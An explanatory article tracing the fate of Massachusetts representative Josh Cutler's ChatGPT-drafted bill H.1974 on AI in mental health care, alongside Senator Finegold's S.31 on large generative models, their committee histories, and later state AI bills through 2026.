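# What happened to Josh Cutler's ChatGPT-drafted AI bill in the Massachusetts legislature

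## The bill Cutler filed in January 2023

*An Act regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), better known as H.1974, was a Massachusetts bill on the use of AI in mental health care. State representative Josh Cutler drafted it with ChatGPT and filed it in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot. The bill never came to a vote on passage. In June 2024 a committee put it into a study order, a step that usually ends a bill's progress. State senator Barry Finegold filed a separate ChatGPT-drafted bill, S.31, the same month as Cutler's. It dealt with companies that operate large AI models.

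Cutler, a Democrat from Pembroke, represented the 6th Plymouth district, which covers Duxbury, Pembroke and parts of Hanson and Halifax, according to the Whitman-Hanson Express. iBerkshires described him as a six-term representative and House chair of the Labor and Workforce Development committee. AI was a small part of his workload. The Massachusetts General Court lists some 70 bills from that session with Cutler as a lead sponsor, on subjects from greywater plumbing to youth sports referees. Fourteen went to the labor committee, and four, including H.1974, went to the mental health committee. Cutler left the House in February 2024 for a post in the governor's administration, while the bill was still in committee.

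### How a Massachusetts bill moves

The Massachusetts legislature, formally called the General Court, has a House of 160 members and a Senate of 40. It sits in two-year sessions, and H.1974 belonged to the 193rd, which covered 2023 and 2024. To introduce a bill, a legislator files a petition with the bill attached. Most petitions are due by the third Friday of January after a general election, according to House Clerk Steven James's *Legislative Procedure Primer*. The clerk assigns each petition a docket number in order of arrival and later replaces most docket numbers with bill numbers. The bill then goes to a joint committee, a panel of representatives and senators that handles one subject. The Massachusetts General Court's *General Court Glossary* (2024) counts 34 such committees.

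The committee holds a public hearing, where anyone may testify, and later meets in executive session to decide what to report. A favorable report recommends that the bill pass, as filed or with changes. The committee may also write a new draft to replace one or more of the bills before it. Otherwise it can report that a bill "ought not to pass", send it to another committee, or place it in a study order.

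In theory, a study order sends a bill away for more study, but James explains that committees often use it to avoid a deadline. Joint Rule 10 requires them to report on their bills by a set day early in the session's second year (the first Wednesday of February in James's primer, the third Wednesday of March in the 2024 glossary). If the legislature enforces the rule, an unreported bill goes onto the calendar with a negative recommendation. Committees can ask for more time, and often do. Bills in a study order end up with the Rules committee of the House or the Senate, which has no such deadline. Occasionally the joint committee asks for one back, and a favorable report then tends to follow quickly. But hundreds of bills stay in their study orders until the session ends, and James says in the primer that supporters should worry when a bill they favor goes into one.

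After a favorable report, a bill must still go through several steps to become law. The clerk sends most bills that would cost the state money or bring in revenue to the House or Senate Ways and Means committee, which reviews them before any floor vote. Health care bills go first to the Joint Committee on Health Care Financing, and then to Ways and Means if they would cost $100,000 or more. H.1974 would probably have taken the health care route. A scheduling committee then places the bill on the calendar. According to the Massachusetts General Court's *How an Idea Becomes a Law*, members debate the bill at a second reading, another committee checks it for legality and conflicts with existing law, and members debate and vote again at a third reading. The other chamber repeats the process. Once both chambers have enacted the same text, the governor has ten days to sign it, veto it or return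 it with amendments.

### Drafting and filing

Cutler described the drafting in a LinkedIn post that WBZ NewsRadio quoted: "I entered a very brief query and it generated this legislation". He called the software "rather amazing, and somewhat terrifying at the same time", and said AI's rise brings a need for protections and guardrails. On this account, ChatGPT wrote the bill and Cutler filed it. The news site CommonWealth Beacon called the bill "co-written" by ChatGPT, which suggests a larger human share. Neither description shows how much Cutler edited. A short query could produce a complete document. At about the same time, US representative Ted Lieu of California had ChatGPT write an entire congressional resolution from a two-sentence prompt, as LexisNexis reported in *ChatGPT draws state lawmakers attention to AI*.

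Cutler's petition reached the House clerk on 16 January 2023 and became House docket 676. Finegold filed *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) four days later. Representative Vanna Howard joined Cutler's petition on 27 February as its only cosponsor. Howard also signed at least two of Cutler's three other bills before the mental health committee, so the signature may reflect an interest in mental health more than a view about AI.

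### Cutler's reasons

Cutler acknowledged to CommonWealth Beacon that he had used ChatGPT partly to get attention, calling it "kind of a 'gee whiz shiny object' kind of thing". He cared more about the bill's substance, which he thought was necessary. He chose behavioral health as a starting point and hoped lawmakers would go on to "take a look at AI in all facets of policy."

Cutler argued for acting early. He said legislators had not always kept ahead of the internet and should try to do better with AI. He saw AI mental health services as a coming concern that had not yet spread through medicine, which he considered "all the more reason to do it now". In another LinkedIn statement, quoted by LexisNexis, he tied the bill to the growth of telehealth and wrote that AI-driven mental health care was "no longer just a futuristic concept". He added that there might be beneficial uses, but that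 any use in this field needed careful scrutiny to protect patients. Cutler also stressed to CommonWealth Beacon that the bill was not a ban and would set up an approval process and some rules on privacy and patient choice.

Earlier in 2023, the founder of Koko, an emotional support chat service, announced that about 4,000 people had received replies at least partly written by a GPT chatbot. Koko had not told these people the full extent of the AI's role, and academics and lawyers objected. CommonWealth Beacon cited the episode to show why the bill's disclosure rule was timely, while a shortage of counselors was pushing people toward online services.

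### What the text required

The bill is short and starts with definitions. It defines artificial intelligence as any technology that can simulate human intelligence. Its examples include natural language processing, machine learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. OpenAI had used that method for ChatGPT. A licensed mental health professional is anyone with a state license to provide mental health services, such as a psychiatrist, psychologist, counselor or clinical social worker. Mental health services are those that such a professional provides to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness or emotional or behavioral disorders.

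A professional who wants to provide such services through AI must first seek approval from the relevant licensing board, the state body that licenses and disciplines members of the profession. This requirement clearly covers a therapy chatbot. Software that tidies a psychologist's session notes also meets the bill's wide definition of AI, but it is debatable whether the psychologist is then treating anyone "through" it, and a board would have had to decide.

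The bill also requires that the AI system be designed to prioritize the safety and well-being of the people seeking treatment, and that a licensed professional continuously monitor it to make sure it is safe and effective. "Continuously" could mean that a clinician follows every exchange in real time, or that someone checks the system's output at regular intervals. The first reading would use up much of the clinical time that a chatbot might save. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit et al., 2025), a review of legislation in all 50 states, lists Massachusetts among four states whose bills proposed real-time supervision or continuous monitoring, without distinguishing between the two.

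Two clauses of the bill set out what a professional who uses AI must do for patients. The first requires the professional to inform patients that their treatment involves AI and give them the option of treatment from a licensed mental health professional. The second requires the professional to disclose the use of AI in advance and obtain informed consent. A counselor who follows the second clause has already informed the patient, so the first adds only the option of a human professional. The duplication may come from ChatGPT's drafting, but people write redundant statutes too, so it proves little about who wrote which line. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Businesses and Professions* (2023), which five representatives introduced that April, repeats H.1974 almost word for word and keeps both clauses.

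The clause offering patients a human option is also awkwardly worded. A patient whose counselor uses a chatbot already has a licensed professional, so read literally, the clause offers what the patient already has. Cutler presumably meant treatment by a person, without the AI.

Under the bill's only enforcement clause, the licensing board can discipline a licensed professional who breaks the rules. The bill has no fines and gives patients no new right to sue.

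### Whom it reached

H.1974 would fully cover a licensed counselor who has patients talk to a chatbot between appointments as part of their therapy. The counselor would have to seek the licensing board's approval before starting, use a system designed for safety, and make sure a licensed professional monitors it. They would also have to tell each patient about the chatbot beforehand, get the patient's consent, and offer the choice of a human instead. A counselor who skipped any of this would risk discipline, which is a serious threat to someone who needs a license to work.

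A company might offer a chatbot directly to the public for help with anxiety or low mood, with no clinician involved. The conversations may closely resemble the counselor's, but no licensed professional provides them, so they are apparently not "mental health services" as the bill defines the term. The duties to seek approval, disclose and obtain consent all fall on licensed professionals, which the company is not. The clause on safe design covers any AI system used for mental health services, so the definition excludes the company there too. A board also could not discipline a business that holds no license from it. If the company hired licensed therapists to work alongside the chatbot, the bill would bind the therapists but not the company.

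H.1974, which news coverage discussed alongside the Koko scandal, would have required disclosure in that case only if licensed professionals had been providing the service. The bill would apparently have changed nothing for an emotional support chat without them.

Representative Jetton's Texas bill of the same year, *An Act relating to the provision of artificial intelligence mental health services*, was worded differently. It defined the service by its use of AI to provide counseling or therapy, regardless of who offered it. It barred any "person" from providing such a service unless a state commission had approved the AI application after tests showed it to be competent and safe. The provider also had to be a licensed professional or keep one available to users at all times. Violators faced discipline under the professional licensing laws whether or not they held a license. Similar wording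 would cover the company in the second case, though it is less clear how professional discipline would affect a firm without a license.

Shumate and colleagues searched for bills from 2022 to 2025 and found 793, of which 143 had some bearing on AI in mental health. Seventeen of the 143 gave licensing boards some form of oversight, and they cite H.1974 as one that would have had boards approve clinical use. They see advantages in board oversight, because boards can set clinically informed standards and adjust them over time, but they doubt that clinicians have the expertise to judge whether an algorithm is reliable or biased. They are more critical of laws that bind only licensed clinicians, because these leave life coaches, self-help platforms and AI developers with little regulation. A developer can avoid such a law by selling its product as a wellness tool or a companion, while the burden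 falls on the professionals most likely to use AI responsibly. Their examples include the Rhode Island bill, which is worded almost identically to H.1974, so the criticism applies to H.1974 too.

The bill did roughly what Cutler set out to do. CommonWealth Beacon described its purpose as regulating AI if it made its way into professionally licensed care, and Cutler spoke of "some basic guardrails". Licensing boards already had power over the people the bill named, so Massachusetts would not have needed a new agency to enforce it. But relying on those boards meant the bill left out chatbots that people use without a therapist.

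## From committee referral to study order, 2023–2024

On 16 February 2023 the House referred H.1974 to the Joint Committee on Mental Health, Substance Use and Recovery, and the Senate agreed the same day. The bill stayed with that committee for almost 16 months. The legislature's official history of the bill has only six entries, three of which are about scheduling a single hearing.

### The July 2023 hearing

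On 28 June the committee scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of 10 July. The bill's history lists a cancellation on 29 June, marked "new hearing TBD", and then a new hearing with the same date, time and room. The history of *An Act to further enhance behavioral health workforce development* (2023), another Cutler bill on the agenda, shows the same reversal on 29 June. The change was therefore not specific to H.1974, and may have been a clerical correction.

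The hearing's webcast, on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Mental Health, Substance Use and Recovery* (2023) page, lasts two hours and 20 minutes. The agenda has ten bills, which would allow 14 minutes for each if the time were divided evenly. H.1974 was the only one about AI. Most of the others dealt with the workforce or access to care, including loan repayment for behavioral health workers, licenses for recovery coaches and mental health care around childbirth.

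The hearing page lists no witnesses and includes no written testimony. Massachusetts committees did not have to publish testimony then, as GBH reported in *What some State House sunshine could show us* (2024). A bill called the Sunlight Act would have required them to post their votes online and make written testimony public. The Joint Rules Committee endorsed it in January 2024, after the July hearing, and it moved on to Senate Ways and Means. CommonWealth Beacon interviewed Cutler while his own bill was in committee, but its article mentions neither the hearing nor any supporter or opponent of the bill.

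### The February deadline

Joint Rule 10 gave committees until 7 February 2024 to report on their bills. In a blog post, state senator Jo Comerford (2024) called sending a bill to study "a euphemism for ending that bill's journey for that session". The Worcester Business Journal described the deadline as "more of a suggestion than a rule" and noted that an extension does not always signal a lack of support.

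On 5 February the mental health committee asked for more time, until 15 May, on 13 Senate bills and 14 House bills. The Massachusetts General Court's text of the request lists neither H.1974 nor any of the 29 other House bills that later went into the same study order. The committee may already have decided against all 30, but omission did not necessarily mean rejection. The request also omitted H.1975, Cutler's bill on two childhood psychiatric syndromes, which the committee reported favorably a month later.

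The committee may have decided on some of the House bills well before it sent them to study in June. On 12 February, five days after the deadline, it put 18 of its Senate bills into a separate study order, according to the Massachusetts General Court. At least two had counterparts in the June order. LegiPlex's *Massachusetts Senate Bill S2642* (2024) lists a bill to inform prescribers of alternatives to opioids and one to create a commission on disparities in addiction treatment, and the June order includes House bills with the same titles. If the committee decided on each pair together, it had decided on at least some of the June group by mid-February. This would also explain why H.1974 went four months past the deadline with no action and no extension. However, the bill's history gives only the date of the report, not when members made their decision.

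### Study order H.4712

On 6 June 2024 the committee reported a study order, H.4712 (Massachusetts Legislature, *matters before the joint committee on mental health, substance use and recovery*, 2024). It authorized the committee to study 30 House bills, including H.1974, and to report by 31 December 2024. Representative Madaro signed it for the committee. The order contains no reasons, either for the group or for any single bill.

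The 30 bills had little in common except that they were before the same committee. The list on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, includes bills on opioid labels, fentanyl test strips, halfway houses, mental health care in prisons, and children's mental health and social media, as well as one to create a commission on post-traumatic stress disorder. Putting so many unrelated bills into one order is an efficient way to clear a docket, but it is hard to see how the committee could have studied them all seriously in under seven months.

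The order records one dissent, from Representative Xiarhos. The dissent applied to the whole order, so it does not show that Xiarhos supported H.1974, or which of the 30 bills Xiarhos opposed sending to study.

The phrase "reported favorably" in the history of H.4712 means that the committee recommended its own study order, not the bills inside it. The order went to the Joint Rules Committee and then, on the same day, to House Rules, where it remained in mid-November. In July, the mental health committee sent House Rules a second order, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Study Order* (2024), covering four House bills that had all received the February extension. The second order's history ends on 31 December 2024 with the words "No further action taken", and H.4712 very probably ended the same way. No study report on the 30 bills has been found, and the official history of H.1974 lists no action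 after 6 June.

The committee put 52 bills into study in 2024 through the three orders. These included six of the ten bills from the July 2023 hearing, so H.1974 had the same outcome as most bills heard that day.

### Cutler's resignation and the vacant seat

Cutler had left the House before any of these orders. In early January 2024 Governor Maura Healey's administration announced his appointment as undersecretary of apprenticeship, work-based learning and policy in the state's labor and workforce office. His resignation took effect at noon on 4 February 2024, according to his letter as quoted in the Franklin Observer's *State GOP Complains of Stonewalling in 6th Plymouth* (2024). The mental health committee filed its request for extensions the next day, two days before the deadline.

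The new post followed from Cutler's work as House chair of the labor committee. iBerkshires reported that it put him in charge of the Division of Apprentice Standards, expanding career pathways in schools, and policy on the future of work. Cutler called it a chance to advance the workforce issues he had championed in the legislature. The Whitman-Hanson Express listed the main bills he had led, which covered wage transparency, a tax credit for hiring disabled people, apprenticeship standards, and work for people leaving prison. The list did not include H.1974, which suggests that the AI bill was not central to his record, despite the attention it drew.

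House Speaker Ronald Mariano declined to hold a special election before the busiest part of the session. The state Republican party accused him of putting politics ahead of the district and fearing that a Republican would do well there (MassGOP, 2024). The charge was partisan, but the party was right that the district would have no representative during the session's main decisions. The seat was still empty when the committee reported H.4712 in June.

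Republican Ken Sweezey won the seat in November 2024. He beat Democrat Rebecca Coletta, Cutler's friend and law partner, by 52.9% to 47.0%, after losing to Cutler two years earlier by about 12 percentage points, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts House of Representatives 6th Plymouth District*. It was one of two House seats that Republicans flipped that year, as Dearing (2024) noted in *State Rep.-elect Ken Sweezey on GOP gains in Massachusetts*. When Sweezey took office on 1 January 2025, the district had been without a representative for almost 11 months, and it was too late for him to help bills from the old session.

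### Did the resignation sink the bill?

The timing gives some reason to think that Cutler's departure hurt the bill. A lead sponsor can ask the committee chairs for an extension, answer objections and offer to rewrite a bill that members dislike. H.1974 lost its lead sponsor three days before the deadline, when such help is most useful, and no successor took over. It had only one cosponsor, Vanna Howard, and no Senate version. Cutler had announced his departure a month earlier, so the committee knew he was leaving when it chose which bills needed more time.

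But the committee had held the bill for nearly a year while Cutler was in office, and had not advanced it in the seven months after the hearing. Cutler sponsored only three of the 30 bills in H.4712, so his departure cannot explain the order as a whole. His other bills from the session are a better test of whether his departure mattered, since they lost their sponsor on the same day.

| Bill | Subject | Committee | What happened |
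|---|---|---|---|
| H.1974 | AI in mental health services | Mental health | Study order, 6 June 2024 |
| H.1972 | Access to mental health services and risk assessment | Mental health | Study order, 6 June 2024 |
| H.1973 | Behavioral health workforce | Mental health | Study order, 6 June 2024 |
| H.1975 | Two childhood psychiatric syndromes | Mental health | Favorable report, 4 March 2024; died in House Ways and Means |
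| H.1851 | Workforce training | Labor | Favorable report, 29 February 2024; died in House Ways and Means |
| H.1857 | Apprenticeship standards | Labor | Favorable report, 12 August 2024; died in House Ways and Means |
| H.1849 | Salary transparency | Labor | Merged into a new draft, September 2023; became law, 31 July 2024 |

The closest comparison to H.1974 is *An Act relative to PANDAS/PANS* (2023), or H.1975, because the same committee handled it. PANDAS and PANS are syndromes in which children suddenly develop psychiatric symptoms, and the bill would have had two state departments use established clinical criteria for them. Cutler was its only lead sponsor, but the committee reported it favorably on 4 March 2024, a month after he left, and it reached House Ways and Means on 18 April. So the committee did not drop all of Cutler's bills when he resigned. However, H.1974 had only one late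 signature, while H.1975 had several cosponsors. Senators Patrick O'Connor and Jason Lewis had also petitioned for a Senate bill of the same name, which the committee reported favorably that March. This broader support may have helped H.1975 survive the loss of its sponsor.

Two of the bills sent to study help separate the effect of Cutler's departure from other causes. He shared the lead on the workforce bill heard in July 2023 and on *An Act expanding access to mental health services* (2023) with Representative Kathleen LaNatra, who stayed in the House. Howard had also signed both. Both still ended up in H.4712, on the same day as H.1974, so having a lead sponsor in office was not enough to save a bill in this committee.

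The labor committee's bills are weaker evidence. *An Act relative to apprenticeship standards* (H.1857, 2023) received two extensions, the second to 31 July 2024. It went to House Ways and Means on 12 August, more than six months after Cutler left, and went no further. But Cutler had chaired the labor committee for the House, so its members had worked with him closely, and his new job covered apprenticeship standards. The bill may have kept an ally in the administration that H.1974 lacked. *An Act relative to workforce training* (2023), which dealt with blockchain technology, moved sooner, on 29 February, but its other lead sponsor, Kate Lipper-Garabedian, could still argue for it.

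The salary transparency bill was the most successful of the group. The labor committee merged H.1849 with similar bills in September 2023, as the Massachusetts General Court's text of the new draft shows. The House passed the result by 148 to 8 in October, while Cutler was still a member, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A committee of negotiators from both chambers settled the final text in July 2024. The House negotiators included Brandy Fluker Oakley, who had joined Cutler's original petition, according to the Massachusetts governor's office's *Governor Healey Signs Wage Equity Legislation* (2024). Others carried the bill into law without Cutler, but it had the support of a broad coalition of labor and business groups and had already passed both chambers in different forms, while H.1974 had not left its first committee.

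These comparisons show that a bill could advance after Cutler left, but not what would have happened to H.1974 if he had stayed. Earlier sessions are more useful for that question because the same committee handled his bills while he was in the House. In 2019 Cutler filed *An Act establishing a behavioral health workforce development trust fund* (2019) and a related bill, *An Act relative to funding the Behavioral Health Workforce Development Trust Fund* (2019). The committee put both into a study order on 20 February 2020. Cutler refiled the first bill in the next session. The committee obtained three extensions before putting it into a study order on 6 September 2022, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the 2021 bill. These bills were about money and staffing, not AI, and three cases are too few for a reliable rate. But they show that Cutler's bills could be sent to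 study while he was in the House, even when he had a second session to build support.

H.1974 would therefore probably have gone into study even if Cutler had stayed, though his departure may have removed a small chance of an extension or a rewrite. The committee did not explain why it turned the bill down. Members may have doubted that licensing boards could judge AI systems, or had other priorities among the dozens of bills before them. They may also have preferred to leave AI to the technology committee, which had produced a new draft, S.2539, in December 2023.

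## Finegold's bill in the technology committee, 2023–2024

Finegold's bill, S.31, went to the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (the technology committee) on 16 February 2023. Cutler's bill never went to that committee, but the two are easy to confuse because both were sent to their committees on the same day and news reports often covered them together. The Massachusetts General Court history of S.31 is even shorter than that of H.1974. After the referral, it lists a hearing in July and a new draft in December that absorbed the bill.

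### Drafting with ChatGPT

Finegold, a Democrat from Andover, needed more than the single short query that Cutler described. He said that he and his staff had to "nudge" the program with several prompts to get a workable draft, according to Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, a reprint of a MassLive interview. He told WBZ NewsRadio that they had to add the attorney general's role, the risk assessments and the measures against plagiarism, so the main ideas seem to have come from people. He estimated that ChatGPT "got us 70 percent of the way there", and compared it to self-driving cars, which he said are great until it snows. The figure is an impression and doesn't show which parts his staff wrote. The bill's last section discloses ChatGPT's help and attributes any errors to the "human authors".

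Finegold wanted to show what the technology could do and to argue for regulating it early. He said government had failed to put guardrails on Facebook and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He considered a watermark the most important part of the bill, because it would show people that a text came from a machine. New York City's schools had just blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks, and Finegold thought they would not have done so if its output had carried a watermark.

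### What S.31 would have required

*Bill S.31* would have added a chapter on generative AI to state law. It would have applied to any company operating a "large-scale" model, meaning one with at least one billion parameters that generates text or other output. Parameters are usually the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers, so their count roughly measures its size. The bill defines them more loosely, as any variable or value that controls the model's operation or output, which could include settings that an operator chooses later.

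A threshold of one billion parameters was low even in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than ChatGPT, already had 1.5 billion. The bill would therefore have covered many companies besides the largest developers, whatever they used their models for. It also did not define "operating", so it is unclear whether a business that built a product on OpenAI's model would have had its own duties.

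The bill would have required the companies it covered to meet six standards. The first was that the model "shall not be used" to discriminate against people based on characteristics protected by state or federal law. This appears to make the company responsible for how its customers use the model. If an employer used a chatbot to screen out applicants of a certain religion, the company operating the chatbot could have been in violation without knowing about it.

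The second standard dealt with plagiarism. It required a company either to give all generated text a distinctive watermark, a pattern that identifies it as the model's work, or to offer users a way to check whether the model had produced a particular output. For the second option, a company could have kept a record of outputs and let teachers search it, for example.

Three standards concerned personal data. Companies had to take reasonable security measures to protect the data of people whose information they used in training, obtain informed consent before collecting, using or disclosing anyone's data, and delete or de-identify data no longer needed for the model. The last standard required regular assessments of reasonably foreseeable risks from the design stage onward, but companies did not have to publish the assessments or send them to the state.

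The bill would have taken effect 90 days after passage, and companies would then have had another 90 days to register with the attorney general. They would have had to describe the model's capacity, training data, intended use and design, along with their data practices. The attorney general would have kept a public registry of the companies, though the bill does not specify whether the public would see the descriptions. The attorney general could also have written regulations and sued violators under chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law.

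S.31 would have covered some of the businesses that H.1974 left out. A company offering a chatbot for anxiety, with no therapist involved, would have had to register and meet the six standards if its model was large enough. But S.31 had no rules on clinical safety or supervision, so even if both bills had passed, nobody would have had to check whether such a chatbot was suitable for helping people with anxiety.

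### The hearing of 13 July 2023

The technology committee heard S.31 on 13 July 2023, three days after the mental health committee's hearing on H.1974. Senator Adam Gomez had become S.31's only cosponsor on 10 July, according to the Massachusetts General Court. The hearing lasted three hours and 20 minutes and covered 40 bills, an average of five minutes each. The bills listed on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity* (2023) page cover subjects from rural broadband to cryptocurrency.

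Most of the AI testimony that Banker & Tradesman reported was about biased software and the government's use of it. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, supported a pair of bills by Representative Sean Garballey and Senator Jason Lewis to create a commission that would catalog the automated systems state agencies used and advise the legislature on rules. Kade Crockford of the Massachusetts ACLU said it was the third session in which such a bill had come before the committee. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who chaired the committee with Senator Michael Moore, worried that software trained on past parole decisions would repeat the discrimination in them. Representative Simon Cataldo followed Finegold's example and had ChatGPT write part of his testimony. The article describes S.31 but quotes no witness on it.

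The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed S.31 in writing (CCIA, 2023). It urged the committee to study AI further before considering the bill, and raised three objections.

The strongest objection was to the consent rule. As written, the rule covered all data that a company held about anyone, even for products unrelated to its AI model. CCIA warned that this could interfere with services such as spam filtering, and asked the committee to limit the rule to data used for the model. That would have fixed the drafting error, but developers would still have needed consent from everyone whose text they used to train a large model, and they could hardly ask so many people.

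CCIA also argued that watermarks were not foolproof and that users could probably remove them with other tools. This concern was reasonable, though the bill let companies offer a checking process instead. CCIA's third objection was that the bill left almost every detail to the attorney general and did not specify what relief a lawsuit could seek. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the bill relied on section 4 of chapter 93A, which already allows the attorney general to seek injunctions and civil penalties.

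### What S.2539 kept

On 28 December 2023 the committee replaced 13 bills, including S.31 but not H.1974, with a new draft, S.2539, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023). Three of the 13 were Finegold's. Judging by the titles, only S.31 was about AI, and most of the others dealt with data breaches, cyberattacks and the state's computer systems.

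The new draft reflected that mix. Most of its 45 pages are about cybersecurity, including a board to write a state cybersecurity code, a team to respond to attacks, and wider duties to report data breaches. The main AI provisions are in section 17, which would have created a 21-member Automated Decision Making Control Board to oversee "automated decision systems", meaning software that aims to aid or replace human decisions. The board would have had to survey the use of such systems, publish a list of those in government use, and write rules for them. The board is much closer to the Garballey and Lewis commission than to S.31, although their bills were not among the 13 either. It would have been stronger than a commission that could only advise.

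Section 17(f)(iv), which directs the board to regulate training data, keeps the data rules from Finegold's bill, S.31, in nearly the same words. It lists security measures, informed consent, and the deletion or de-identification of data no longer needed.

| Subject | S.31 | S.2539 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Companies operating generative models with at least one billion parameters | Government bodies and other entities in the state that use automated decision systems |
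| Data security, consent and deletion | Direct duties on companies | Matters for the new board to regulate |
| Discrimination | Ban on discriminatory use of the model | Board rules on fairness, and government policies to detect and address unequal effects |
| Watermark or authentication | Required | No equivalent |
| Risk assessments | Regular assessments by each company | No general duty; government bodies must check systems for unequal effects |
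| Registry | Public registry of companies, kept by the attorney general | Published list of systems that government bodies use |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, under chapter 93A | Board or attorney general, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation |

Despite the similar wording, S.31 would have required a company to obtain consent once the law took effect, while S.2539 would have imposed no such duty until the cybersecurity board defined consent and adopted a rule. S.2539 gave the board a year to issue its first standards but set no deadline for the consent rule.

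It is also unclear how far the rules would have applied to a company like OpenAI. S.2539 mainly addressed those who use automated systems to help make decisions, and a company offering a chatbot that writes essays does not obviously fit that description. But the board's power to regulate training data was not limited to users, so the board might have tried to apply it to developers.

The changes met two of CCIA's objections. The committee dropped the watermark requirement and put the consent rule under the heading of training data, which is roughly the limit CCIA had requested. But the new board had at least as much discretion as S.31 would have given the attorney general. The committee may have acted on CCIA's letter, or it may have just added a few of Finegold's clauses to a proposal for a board that its members already wanted.

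### The stop in Senate Ways and Means

The committee reported S.2539 favorably and sent it to Senate Ways and Means the same day. Wilmington Apple's *State Senator Barry R. Finegold* (2024) therefore lists S.31 among Finegold's bills "reported favorably". This is procedurally correct, and S.31 got further than H.1974, but S.2539 was a different bill with a few of S.31's clauses.

On 6 June 2024, Moore tried to advance parts of S.2539 by offering an amendment to a bill on the state's information technology. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2811* (2024) reuses the cybersecurity sections of S.2539 and would have let the cybersecurity board set standards on AI, but it omits the board on automated decisions, which was the last remaining part of S.31.

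In July Moore proposed an amendment on cybersecurity and AI standards to the economic development bill, which suggests that the June attempt had failed. He withdrew it, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. The Senate rejected another amendment, for a technology fund like the one in S.2539, but adopted Moore's amendment on robotics. As described in Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*, the robotics amendment resembled the restrictions on armed robots in S.2539. Moore did not mention it in his November summary of the final bill, so negotiators probably dropped it.

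S.2539 stayed in Senate Ways and Means for a year. Its history ends on 31 December 2024 with "No further action taken", though it returned in the next session as S.49. Another Finegold bill, *An Act relative to disinformation in elections* (2024), which dealt with election deepfakes, stopped at the same point after the technology committee reported it in June.

### What Massachusetts adopted by the end of 2024

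Most of what the state adopted on AI in 2024 was advice or funding. In February Governor Healey created an AI Strategic Task Force, a purely advisory body of 26 people from government, universities, business and labor. The Massachusetts Governor's Office's *Governor Healey Signs Executive Order Establishing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Task Force* (2024) names both chairs of the technology committee as members, along with staff from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Massachusetts EO 629 (AI Strategic Task Force)* (2024), gave the task force five objectives. One was to recommend policies on responsible AI, including bias, privacy and security. The others mainly concerned investment, jobs and AI adoption.

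In April the attorney general's office issued an advisory that existing consumer protection law applies to those who develop, supply or use AI. According to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Massachusetts*, the advisory warned against selling defective AI systems or misrepresenting their performance. It covered some of the same companies as S.31 but did not create a registry or require a watermark. The legislature passed one law on AI content that year, which banned sharing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

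Two larger laws authorized capital spending on AI, though the state did not have to spend the full amounts. The FutureTech Act, which Healey signed in July, authorized $25 million for AI projects in state government, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Strengthening Massachusetts’ Economic Leadership*, the economic development law of November 2024, authorized another $103 million in grants to develop AI and encourage its use. Healey had asked for $100 million for an AI hub, and the law reserved at least $3 million of the final sum for a center in Worcester on AI in finance. The task force's report that year also centered on the hub.

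The economic development bill also contained a temporary ban on distributing deceptive audio or video, including deepfakes, within 90 days of an election. The legislature enacted the bill on 14 November, nine days after the 2024 election, and the ban was due to expire on 1 February 2025. Healey signed part of the bill on 20 November and sent some sections back with amendments, according to FastDemocracy (2024). Even if she signed the section containing the ban, it came too late for the 2024 election, although Senator Michael Moore's *Sweeping Economic Development Bill Passes Massachusetts Legislature* (2024) credits it with protecting the public during that election.

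## Massachusetts AI bills in 2025 and 2026

A bill that began as a health insurance measure brought AI in mental health care back before the legislature in October 2025. In July 2026, Finegold again proposed regulating AI companies, this time with rules aimed at far larger models than the ones S.31 targeted. Neither set of rules had become law by early December 2026.

### From health insurance to therapy

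For the 2025–2026 session, Moore and Senator James Eldridge filed S.46, which dealt with health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The technology committee scheduled a hearing for 11 September 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature, and on 16 October replaced the bill with a new draft, S.2632. The draft, *An Act relative to the use of artificial intelligence* (Massachusetts Senate, 2025), kept the title of S.46 but opened with a long section on therapy.

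The insurance half of S.2632 would let insurers use software to review requests for care, but not to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician could make that decision. Unlike the therapy half, it would also let patients sue over violations for up to $5,000 each, or their actual losses if higher, plus punitive damages.

S.2632 then went to the Joint Committee on Health Care Financing, which H.1974 never reached. On 19 March 2026 the Senate extended that committee's deadline to 31 March, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

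### The counselor and the company under S.2632

S.2632 would let therapists use AI for office work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as keeping therapy notes or finding referrals. The therapist would take full responsibility for the results. AI could also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviewed and approved it. But AI could not make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect emotions, or take part in "therapeutic communication" with a client, a broad term that includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress.

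Under H.1974, a counselor could have used a chatbot to talk with patients between appointments, with board approval, monitoring and the patients' consent. S.2632 would prohibit this even with consent. After a hearing, the state's Division of Occupational Licensure could impose a civil penalty on the counselor of up to $10,000 per violation.

S.2632 would expressly allow counselors to use AI software for help with session notes, while H.1974 left it unclear whether such software needed a board's approval. The patient would have to consent in writing if the session is recorded or transcribed. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent, and the patient could withdraw consent at any time.

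H.1974's consent rule was looser in form but broader, applying to any treatment that involved AI. Under S.2632, a therapist could apparently have AI draft a treatment plan from typed notes without telling the patient. The ban on therapeutic communication makes disclosure less important, since patients would never discuss their treatment with a machine, but some would still want to know that software had drafted their plan.

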